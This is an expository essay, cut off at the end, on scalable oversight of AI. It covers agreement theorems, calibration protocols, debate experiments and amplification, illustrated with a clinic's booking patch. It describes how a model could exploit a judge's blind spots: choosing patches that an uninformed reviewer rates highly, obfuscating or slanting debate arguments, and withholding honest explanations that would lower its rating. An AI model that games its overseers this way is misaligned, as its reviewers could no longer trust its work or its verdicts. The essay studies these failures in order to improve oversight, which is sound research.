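Suppose a and b are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One party sees only a, the other sees only b, and each estimates the probability that the bits differ. Whatever the first party sees, the other bit has a 50% chance of being different, so the first party answers 1/2. The second answers 1/2 for the same reason. Each would have given this answer whatever they had seen, so neither learns anything from the other. They agree immediately and have no reason to continue, although they could tell for certain whether the bits differ if they shared what they saw.

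Something similar could happen with a later version of the clinic's patch that uses a lock. The patch and the clinic's other software might each use either of two locks when changing the appointment list. Unless they use the same one, both can change the list at the same time and bookings can still disappear. The reviewer knows which lock the other software uses, and the model knows which one the patch uses. If each thinks the lock they don't know is equally likely to be either one, both will put the chance of lost bookings at 50%. The reviewer could settle the question by telling the model which lock the other software uses, but exchanging probabilities never prompts him to.

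Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree trivially, so he requires agents to make a good-faith effort to reason like Bayesians. The reviewer and the model have made that effort, but it doesn't help them agree.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that parties could agree on a different answer from the one they would reach by pooling their information, but they describe such cases as rare. They write that, with probability 1, their process reaches the pooled answer in a single step. The two-bit case does depend on exactly even odds. If b were 1 with probability 0.51, the party who sees a would answer 0.49 when a is 1 and 0.51 when a is 0. That answer would reveal a, so the other party could solve the problem.

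However, this works only if the parties give exact numbers and pay attention to tiny differences. A reviewer who rounds to the nearest 10% would say 50% in both cases. If ε is 0.1, answers of 0.49 and 0.50 count as agreement, so the exchange would stop before anyone used the information. Cases that are rare for ideal reasoners could therefore be common for real ones. This is one reason to let models exchange arguments as well as numbers, as they do in debate.

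In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet asked when it can be common knowledge that two people assign the same probability to an event. They found that this requires a situation in which it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event occurred, and in which this remains true once the situation itself is common knowledge. The two-bit case meets this condition. The matching answers then reflect the fact that neither party alone can tell whether the event occurred, though together they may know much more.

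### When the parties describe the world differently

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026), for instance, proves that if two people's probabilities are only approximately common knowledge, the quality of the approximation still limits how far apart those probabilities can be.

A harder assumption to drop is that each party knows how the other's information is structured. In the example with four versions, the model could learn from the reviewer's second answer of 1/2 only because it knew that he would have changed his answer for version 3. Aumann argues that this assumption does not make the result less general, because a complete description of a state of the world includes what each person knows in it. Aaronson gives the same answer and adds that messages would be useless without this knowledge. He leaves open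 how a brain with finite storage could represent all the possible states of another brain of the same size. Nayebi drops the common prior but keeps this assumption.

If the parties have different ontologies, they may not share a set of states. The reviewer's states for the patch were "works" and "broken", while the coding model's were possible orders of reads and writes. Pairing each of his states with each of the model's would produce a larger set that covers both. But Aumann's theorem would then require the reviewer to have prior probabilities for orders of reads and writes that he has never thought about.

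The reviewer and the model might also be answering different questions. Suppose the reviewer takes "the patch works" to mean that a booking appears on the screen after he saves it, while the model takes it to mean that no order of events can lose a booking. The reviewer's 95% and the model's 20% could both be reasonable, and bringing them closer together would make at least one of them worse. If the model learned to use "works" as the reviewer does, it could agree with him at 95% without either of them mentioning that a booking might be lost.

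### Calibration in place of ideal reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of these problems by requiring much less of both parties. In its setting, a person and a model see different information about a new case each day. A doctor might notice how a patient reacts to touch, for example, while the model relies on a much larger set of records. The two take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn what happened.

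Both parties have to be *conversation-calibrated*, which means that their predictions are right on average even given what the other party has just said. For example, if the model is conversation-calibrated, 70% of the patches fail on days when the reviewer predicts a 40% chance of failure and the model replies with 70%. Neither party needs a prior, and the two can describe the case in completely different terms.

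This makes disagreement productive. On those days, the reviewer's 40% has an average squared error of 0.30, and the model's 70% has an average squared error of 0.21. The improvement is 0.09, the square of the difference between their predictions. Each further disagreement reduces the error again, and since the error can't fall below zero, the disagreements have to end. Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of days, the parties reach agreement within

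1 / (ε²δ)

rounds on at least a share 1 − δ of the days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that means at most 1,000 rounds on 90% of days, the same as Aaronson's bound. The agreed predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

A thousand rounds is a worst case, but it is still far too many for one patch. The parties can instead exchange recommended actions, such as "merge", "reject" or "test with two users", and stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is nearly as good as their own. This lowers the bound to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, and the reviewer never has to state a probability.

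Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, no matter who it is talking to. There is no similar way to make the person conversation-calibrated. If the reviewer regularly misses problems with simultaneous users, so that patches he gives a 10% chance of failing actually fail 30% of the time, he isn't conversation-calibrated and the guarantee doesn't apply.

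Calibration doesn't solve the two-bit problem either. If the bits are new each day and differ on half of the days, two parties who always answer 1/2 are perfectly calibrated. They agree every day but never find out in advance whether the bits differ. Collina and colleagues cite work by Kong and Schoenebeck and by Frongillo and colleagues on when agreement combines everything the parties know.

The method also depends on both parties learning the true outcome at the end of each day. This is often possible for the weather or a medical test, but the clinic's patch might not lose a booking for two years, and even then the receptionists might assume that the patient had never called. If the clinic records complaints instead of lost bookings, the reviewer and the model can both become well calibrated about complaints. They will then agree, with increasing accuracy, on how likely somebody is to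 notice a fault.

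## Debate: whether argument brings the judge to the right verdict

In the two-lock example, the reviewer and the model agreed on a 50% chance of lost bookings because neither had a reason to mention the lock they knew about. *Debate* gives AI models such a reason. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge, and each can win by bringing up facts that count against the other's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge alone.

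In this form of debate, two models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The model that the judge thinks gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses. Each model can choose its own answer, so neither has to defend one it rates as wrong, but many experiments assign the answers instead.

### A debate about the clinic's patch

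Suppose the coding model adds a line to its patch that locks the appointment list when the function reads it. The model argues that the patch is safe to merge, and a second model, the critic, argues that it can still lose bookings. The critic describes the original fault, in which two runs read the same list and the second to finish erases the first one's booking. The coding model answers that the second run must wait for the lock before reading the list. The critic replies that the clinic's database is in autocommit mode, so it releases the lock as soon as the read finishes, before the function writes anything. The coding model denies that the database is in this mode.

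The two models now disagree about one setting, which the reviewer can look up instead of working out every order in which two runs could read and write. He still has to accept the steps on which the models agree, such as what autocommit does to a lock. He has some reason to accept the critic's claim about autocommit, because the coding model could have won by pointing out an error in it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is running. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the change.

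### Why a short debate could settle a long question

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story because an opponent can refute it by disproving any one part. They consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They illustrate the idea with a debate about counting primes, which can be shown on a small scale. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a debater called Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the three. Alice splits them into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the second claim, so Alice has to name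 the prime, and she says 15. The judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. Each round halves the range, so a false count of the primes up to a million would take about 20 rounds to expose.

The general result treats the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

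∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge agrees with her. A judge working alone can decide problems in the class P, and a judge who checks one model's proposed solution can decide problems in NP. With a debate whose length may grow polynomially, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

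This result depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, the judge must apply H without error, and the evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. They call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

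The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits and a judge that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit in advance. Neither debater could fake a pixel, and the judge had already learned to recognise digits from a few pixels, so it could make some use of whatever they revealed.

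A human judge may not be able to use what the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement about functors follows from three others. The judge has never studied the abstract branch of mathematics that functors belong to, but he might still be able to check the step by its form, as anyone can see that if all A are B and this is an A, then it is a B. Checking the form wouldn't work for an attack on the vault that no person has the concepts to describe. The theorem avoids the problem because H always gives the right verdict on the final step. For people, this means assuming that the debaters can state the decisive step in terms the judge understands.

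A judge may also understand the decisive step but refuse to believe it. If one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other's reply may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including majority votes among judges and training people to judge better.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could expose Alice's false count because he knew how many primes each half contained. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which the honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't find out where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example with primes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test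 showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of her claims is false. To find out which, they would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Bob therefore has to guess which range to challenge. Alice divides that range again, and he has to guess again. If there are ten ranges each time and only one contains a factor, his chance of guessing right in all three rounds is 1 in 1,000. If he guesses wrong in any round, the debate ends on a true statement by Alice, and the judge sides with her.

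In this case, Bob could show the judge the quick test. A critic whose doubts about a patch come from having seen millions of other patches would have nothing comparable to show. If the coding model defended its patch with a hundred plausible claims about the order of events, the critic might be confident that one was false but not know which to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also emerged in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

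One solution is to stop dividing arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which an honest debater can win with limited computation. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. A coding model would have to document why every part of its program works, whereas the debate about the clinic's database needed only the part in dispute.

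Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own method, *prover-estimator debate*, keeps the division into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim as before. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and bets that his probability is too high or too low. If the judge checks that part and Alice has bet "too low", her reward is

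1 − p if the part is true, and −p if it is false,

where p is Bob's probability. If she has bet "too high", the signs are reversed. In earlier rounds, she earns rewards for inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates.

Suppose Alice divides a claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. Bob puts the chance that all ten parts are true at zero, because he knows that one is false. Alice therefore can't profit from a flaw that she is unable to find. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as she divides each claim into very few parts. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts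 and about a billion for ten.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments by doubting every part a little. An honest Alice is sure to win only with a *stable* argument. An argument is stable if, when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Overturning her claim would take errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. If an argument has a hundred steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certainly wrong.

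This condition is hard to meet in arguments about simultaneous users. A patch loses no bookings only if every possible order of events is safe, so a proof that checks the orders one by one is unstable even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding model could supply many tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. But even a thousand tests would miss the clinic's fault if each made only one booking at a time.

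If no stable argument is available, the method rejects the claim, so the clinic loses a good patch but doesn't let a bad one through. Even with a stable argument, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be small. For d levels of division it is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or 1/256 if ρ is 4 and d is 3, and noise in real judges' decisions could easily hide a difference that small. The guarantees also assume that the judge's final checks are correct and that an honest prover knows the answer to every part. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

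### Early experiments and what they compared

None of this theory shows whether actual judges do better after reading a debate. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. Some also compare it with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared all three methods on nine tasks. It also reviewed earlier experiments by groups led by Parrish, Michael and Khan. Many of those experiments used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't.

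| Experiment | Who argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People, for one or two turns | No significant gain in judges' accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People or GPT-4, about a hidden text | Debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, about a hidden text | Weaker judges gained, and more persuasive debaters helped them more |
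| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, on nine tasks | Debate beat consultancy throughout, but clearly beat direct answering only when the text was hidden |

Debate succeeds more easily when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. Debaters who quote from the text give the judge evidence he lacked, so he may judge better even if he can't follow the argument. The clinic's reviewer, by contrast, can see the whole patch and still misses the fault. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over direct answering on tasks where the judges saw everything the debaters saw.

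Consultancy is also easy to beat if the researchers choose the consultant's answer at random, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its own answer, and found that judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose its own answer and an opponent argued against it, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much better at recognising a wrong one.

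If a model is usually right, people can do well just by believing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so someone who always deferred to it would have scored 75% without catching any of its errors. People who consulted the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read short arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model's own score.

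In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, researching GPT-4's answers online made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Both models are old, and the first experiment used only one-turn debates, so the study can't settle whether longer debates work. It does show why researchers need to compare debate with simple deference as well as with an unaided judge.

### What human judges gained in 2026

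*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about. Each person first chose between a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one defending each statement. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and then the person chose again.

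About half the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement seem more plausible. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will find it hard to believe that the United States restricted a market for them in the 1970s. In a 2025 study of debate, Rahman and colleagues had also divided human and LLM judges by their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so that an earlier debate couldn't affect the verdict on a later one.

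Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. This supports debate, but less strongly than a 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started well below 50%. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gained about 9 points. After the debates, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, and 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

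Another group of judges read a debate and then answered a question on a related matter. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, but the increase was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because both groups ended with almost the same accuracy. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers.

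Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both results come from regrouping answers collected in the other experiments. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

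Judges' confidence alone also helped predict whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about 28% of the verdicts. A clinic could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, although a quarter of the confident verdicts in these experiments were wrong.

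### When debate helps a model judge

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, but the change was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, had a statistically significant fall from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models started out much more accurate than the people, although the paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't. Even after its fall, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than the groups of people using weighted votes.

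The researchers also instructed some judge models to hold the false general beliefs. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. It isn't clear how much these results show about whether debate changes a model's beliefs, since a model may stick to a false belief because it is following instructions. Larger panels of LLM judges were no more accurate than small ones. Deliberation significantly improved only panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which fits the earlier evidence that similar models share mistakes.

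*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the whole solution, as the clinic's reviewer does. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Tests or hidden solutions established which answers were correct.

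Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, judges scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

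In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written. With gpt-oss models, for instance, the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed from consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those from debate. The reviewer at the clinic should therefore trace the two simultaneous saves himself before he repeats the critic's conclusion.

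Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. In those three, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a developer who already trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A judge is more useful when nobody knows whether the critic is reliable.

Elasky and colleagues treat these verdicts as *reward labels*, the ratings that developers use to train a model, though they did not train a model on them. In the successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for a clinic with little time, but it is also a reason to doubt that the experiments tested the long narrowing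 of disputes that the theory relies on.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with cooperation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models try to identify the *crux*, the premise or step that makes them disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gives the final verdict. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that one model had initially answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

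| Method | Average accuracy of the verdict |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two models argue independently, without seeing each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Models try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The paper's main result is a gain of 12.9 percentage points over standard debate, in which each model had to keep its initial answer. Standard debate scored about 50%, the same as a coin toss between the two answers, since one of them was always right. The gain over independent arguments is only 5.1 points. Before any discussion, the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so always choosing its answer would have done slightly better than the new method.

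The weak judge also contributed little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted their agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and note that a dishonest one would undermine this method as well as debate. Their test also left out questions on which both models had initially given the same wrong answer. On those questions, the models would have had no disagreement to resolve, and the judge would probably have accepted the error.

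### Whether presentation can change the verdict

A judge who sees the relevant evidence in a debate can still reach the wrong verdict by responding to how a debater presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories that had known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to slant them, choosing either the case against the culprit or the case against the innocent suspect, and left the other side's unchanged. The 68 debates included an unslanted version for each of four stories.

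Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for identifying the culprit. On average, the slant moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise have split evenly between the two suspects, a slant against one of them would raise the share choosing that suspect to about 59%. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of slant, and the estimated effects were all in the same direction, but none was statistically significant by itself.

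The researchers kept only slanted debates that changed at least one LLM judge's verdict in the intended direction and no judge's verdict in the opposite direction. Without this screening, the average effect of a slant could be smaller. But the screened figure may be more relevant for debaters that learn from judges' verdicts, because training would also favour whatever had worked on a judge. The study used only four stories, and real disputes about code differ from detective puzzles in many ways. Debaters have less freedom in how they present a database setting than a suspect's motives, so a debate that ends in something the reviewer can look up should be harder to slant.

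### What a debate gives the judge

In the notation used earlier, the reviewer forms a representation r(x) of a patch and reaches the verdict g(r(x)). A debate adds a transcript t, so the verdict becomes g(r(x, t)). The reviewer has more evidence, but he still interprets it with the concepts he had before, so a good critic has to find a description that fits those concepts. For example, the reviewer can reject the patch without learning what a race condition is if the critic explains that the second save writes back a list that lacks the first booking.

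Some reviewers will learn the concept from the debate anyway. But the rules reward the debaters only for the verdict on this patch, so the debaters have no reason to teach the reviewer anything he could use on the next one. The experiment by Carro and colleagues on related questions comes closest to testing whether judges carry over what they learn, but its result was inconclusive. If judges don't carry it over, the same reviewer could reject the booking patch after a debate and then approve a patch for cancelling appointments that has the same fault, unless the models debate that one too.

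## Amplification: dividing an evaluation into parts a person can judge

After a debate, the clinic's reviewer has a verdict on one patch but may have to start afresh with the next. *Amplification* is meant to build on each verdict. The reviewer splits a question that is too hard for him into smaller ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself, so the reviewer has better assistants for the next question.

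Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this method for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. People can judge some of these tasks by waiting for the results, but a model would learn very slowly from results that take years to arrive.

### How one cycle works

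Call the person H and the model X. For a question Q, the cycle has four steps:

1. H asks a smaller question that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it.
2. H reads the answer, asks another question, and continues for a fixed number of rounds.
3. H uses the answers to give a final answer, A.
4. Developers train X to produce A when it receives Q.

The improved X then becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats. Researchers often call the fourth step *distillation* because it compresses a team's work into one model. Unlike debaters, the copies of X don't argue for assigned sides.

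At first X answers at random and is no help to H, so it learns only what H can answer alone. Once X can answer those questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. If H always asks ten smaller questions and X imitates the results perfectly, an answer from X represents one session of H's work after the first cycle. After the second it represents 11 sessions (H's own and one from each of the ten copies of X), after the third 111, and after the sixth 111,111.

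H would still need a great many sessions to produce enough training examples. Developers therefore train another model to predict which questions he would ask and how he would combine the answers, and they use it in his place most of the time.

The trained X doesn't have to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues note that it might instead use shortcuts that treat the task as a whole. So X could match the team's verdicts without representing the task as the person does, even though the person's way of dividing it shapes every training example.

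### One cycle on the clinic's patch

The reviewer wants to know whether the original patch can lose a booking. He asks four smaller questions:

| Reviewer's question | Answer from a copy of the model |
|---|---|
| Which lines use the appointment list? | One line reads it, and a later line writes it back. |
| Can two runs of the function overlap? | Yes, if two people save at the same time. |
| If both runs read the list before either writes, what does each write back? | The old list plus its own booking. |
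| Does anything stop the second run from overwriting the first? | No. |

He can now work out that the second run erases the first run's booking, so he rejects the patch. Developers add the question and his answer to the training data, along with thousands of others. Later, the model may be able to answer directly whether a patch loses bookings, so he can ask a larger question, such as whether the whole booking system is ready to go live.

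The cycle succeeds because of the second question, but the reviewer originally missed the fault because simultaneous users never occurred to him. If he had asked about variable names and error messages instead, the copies could have answered everything correctly and he would still have approved the patch. Developers would then have trained the model to approve it too. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated X to take over some of the work of choosing questions, and the reviewer could ask a copy what else to check, but that helps only if the copy mentions simultaneous users.

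### What the first experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle. In one, a rule sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the task is to find which item you reach from a given start after applying the rule many times. Forty applications are the same as twenty followed by another twenty, so H can ask X which item you reach after twenty, then ask which item you reach from there after twenty more.

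X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Showing how to divide a problem may take people much less time than solving it.

However, a short computer program played the part of H, and it always divided the puzzle well. When it needed a basic fact, such as where the rule sends a particular item, it received the true answer automatically. The experiments therefore show that the training loop can be stable but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, not that people can divide real tasks.

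They argue that on real tasks the division only has to help a little. If ten copies and a person do 10% better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. To compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, copies could separately estimate the cost, the likely delays and the effect on different groups of passengers. The person would then decide how much each matters, and X would learn the person's priorities from those decisions.

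### Why the judge must know what the model knows

A developer could also use the amplified team as a judge and train a coding model on its verdicts. Let U(y) be the quality of a patch y and B(y) the judge's estimate of it. The coding model learns to choose the patch with the highest verdict it can expect, given everything it knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states when this is harmless: the judge's estimate must be *efficient* relative to the model, which roughly means that the model can't predict the judge's mistakes. For every patch,

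E_model[B(y)] = E_model[U(y)],

so the patch that the model expects to score best is also the one that it expects to be best.

The clinic's reviewer doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the coding model can write a short patch without a lock or a longer one with a lock, and can predict the quality of each patch and the verdict it would get.

| Patch | Quality the model expects | Verdict expected from the reviewer | Verdict expected from an informed judge |
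|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no lock | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Long, with lock | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The reviewer rewards the short patch, while the informed judge rewards the long one. The coding model follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the judge knows.

A judge can have greater general intelligence than the agent and still not be informed in this sense. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent submits part of a Sudoku solution. The judge is better at Sudoku and finds several full solutions, but none matches the part it received, so it can't tell whether that part is correct. The agent can easily settle the matter by showing the rest of its solution. In another example, the agent has to draw a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. Finding a message would prove that the picture is bad, but the agent has no short way to prove that there isn't one. Faults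 in a large program are often similar. One bad order of events shows that the program is faulty, but ruling out every bad order can take a very long argument.

Rewarding the model for explaining itself is an obvious remedy, but it can fail when an honest explanation would lower the model's rating. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a reward that adds the judge's rating of an action to a measure of how informative the explanation is. If the short patch gets 9 without an explanation, and an honest one would earn 2 points but cut the rating to 3, the model scores higher by giving no explanation. Developers could raise the bonus, but the model might then choose patches because they give it a lot to explain.

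The reviewer could instead reject every patch he doesn't understand. But he would lose many good patches, and he would still have accepted the clinic's patch, because he thought he understood it.

Amplification tries to close the gap by giving the reviewer assistants with the model's abilities. Together, the reviewer and the assistants may have all the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge still has to inform the verdict. In the two-lock example, the reviewer and the model together had enough knowledge to settle the question, but neither used it.

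### Reasoning that no team can follow

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano tried to define what it would mean for a team to know enough. A team has the property he calls *ascription universality* if its answers are better informed than any beliefs someone could reasonably ascribe to any computation only slightly less powerful than the team.

The team's beliefs are whatever it says when asked. A computation might not answer questions, so one has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. One might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects White to win. Similarly, if the coding model avoids a design only in programs with several users, one might infer that it "believes" the design loses bookings. The definition allows any reasonable inference, and the team has to do at least as well as all of them.

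Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, since even a true piece of evidence moves some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore takes the viewpoint of an outsider who hears both estimates. If the team gives a patch a probability p of failing and the computation gives it q, the team is better informed in the outsider's eyes if

P(failure | team says p, computation says q) = p.

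Once she knows the team's estimate, she learns nothing more from the computation's. This must hold for every quantity, and it must still hold after she learns almost anything else about the two sets of beliefs.

If an amplified team had this property, the coding model could not expect to benefit from a hidden weakness in its patch, because the team would know about any weakness the model had good reason to count on. The guarantee is only that the outsider doesn't expect the model to fool the team, which is weaker than a proof that it won't. One reader pointed out that the definition requires the team to know every fact the outsider knows, even a random number she has just thought of. Christiano accepts that this dependence on the outsider's viewpoint is a flaw and calls the definition preliminary.

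A team can match some computations fairly easily. If a program forecasts events by deducing them from a few general rules, the team can follow the deductions, see that the rules fit past events, and adopt the rules. A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder to match, because the team has to work out which atoms make up Alice and which make up Bob before it can say what either person is doing.

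The hardest case in the post is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers. It picks the table that maximises a formula while satisfying many constraints, and reads its forecast from one corner. Each row stands for some fact about the world, but nobody has labelled the rows. If past forecasts have been good, the team can learn to trust new ones. Other entries may also contain knowledge, such as that a particular bank is in trouble, but the team can't use it without discovering what the rows mean.

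Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner could find the right labels, because those labels would explain both why the table obeys its constraints and why its forecasts succeed. He calls this argument speculative, and he thinks that none of the practical methods he lists, including amplification with tools for inspecting the model, is plausibly universal without something more.

Dividing the question doesn't obviously help with reasoning of this kind. If a critic model's doubts about a patch come only from having seen millions of others, each of its copies will report the same unexplained doubts. The reviewer could check how often such warnings had been right about older patches. A good record would justify heeding this warning, but he still wouldn't know what the model had noticed and not reported.

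### How errors accumulate

Even when people can follow every part, a divided evaluation has many places to go wrong. If a verdict needs 100 correct answers, and each is correct 99% of the time with independent errors, the chance that all of them are correct is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

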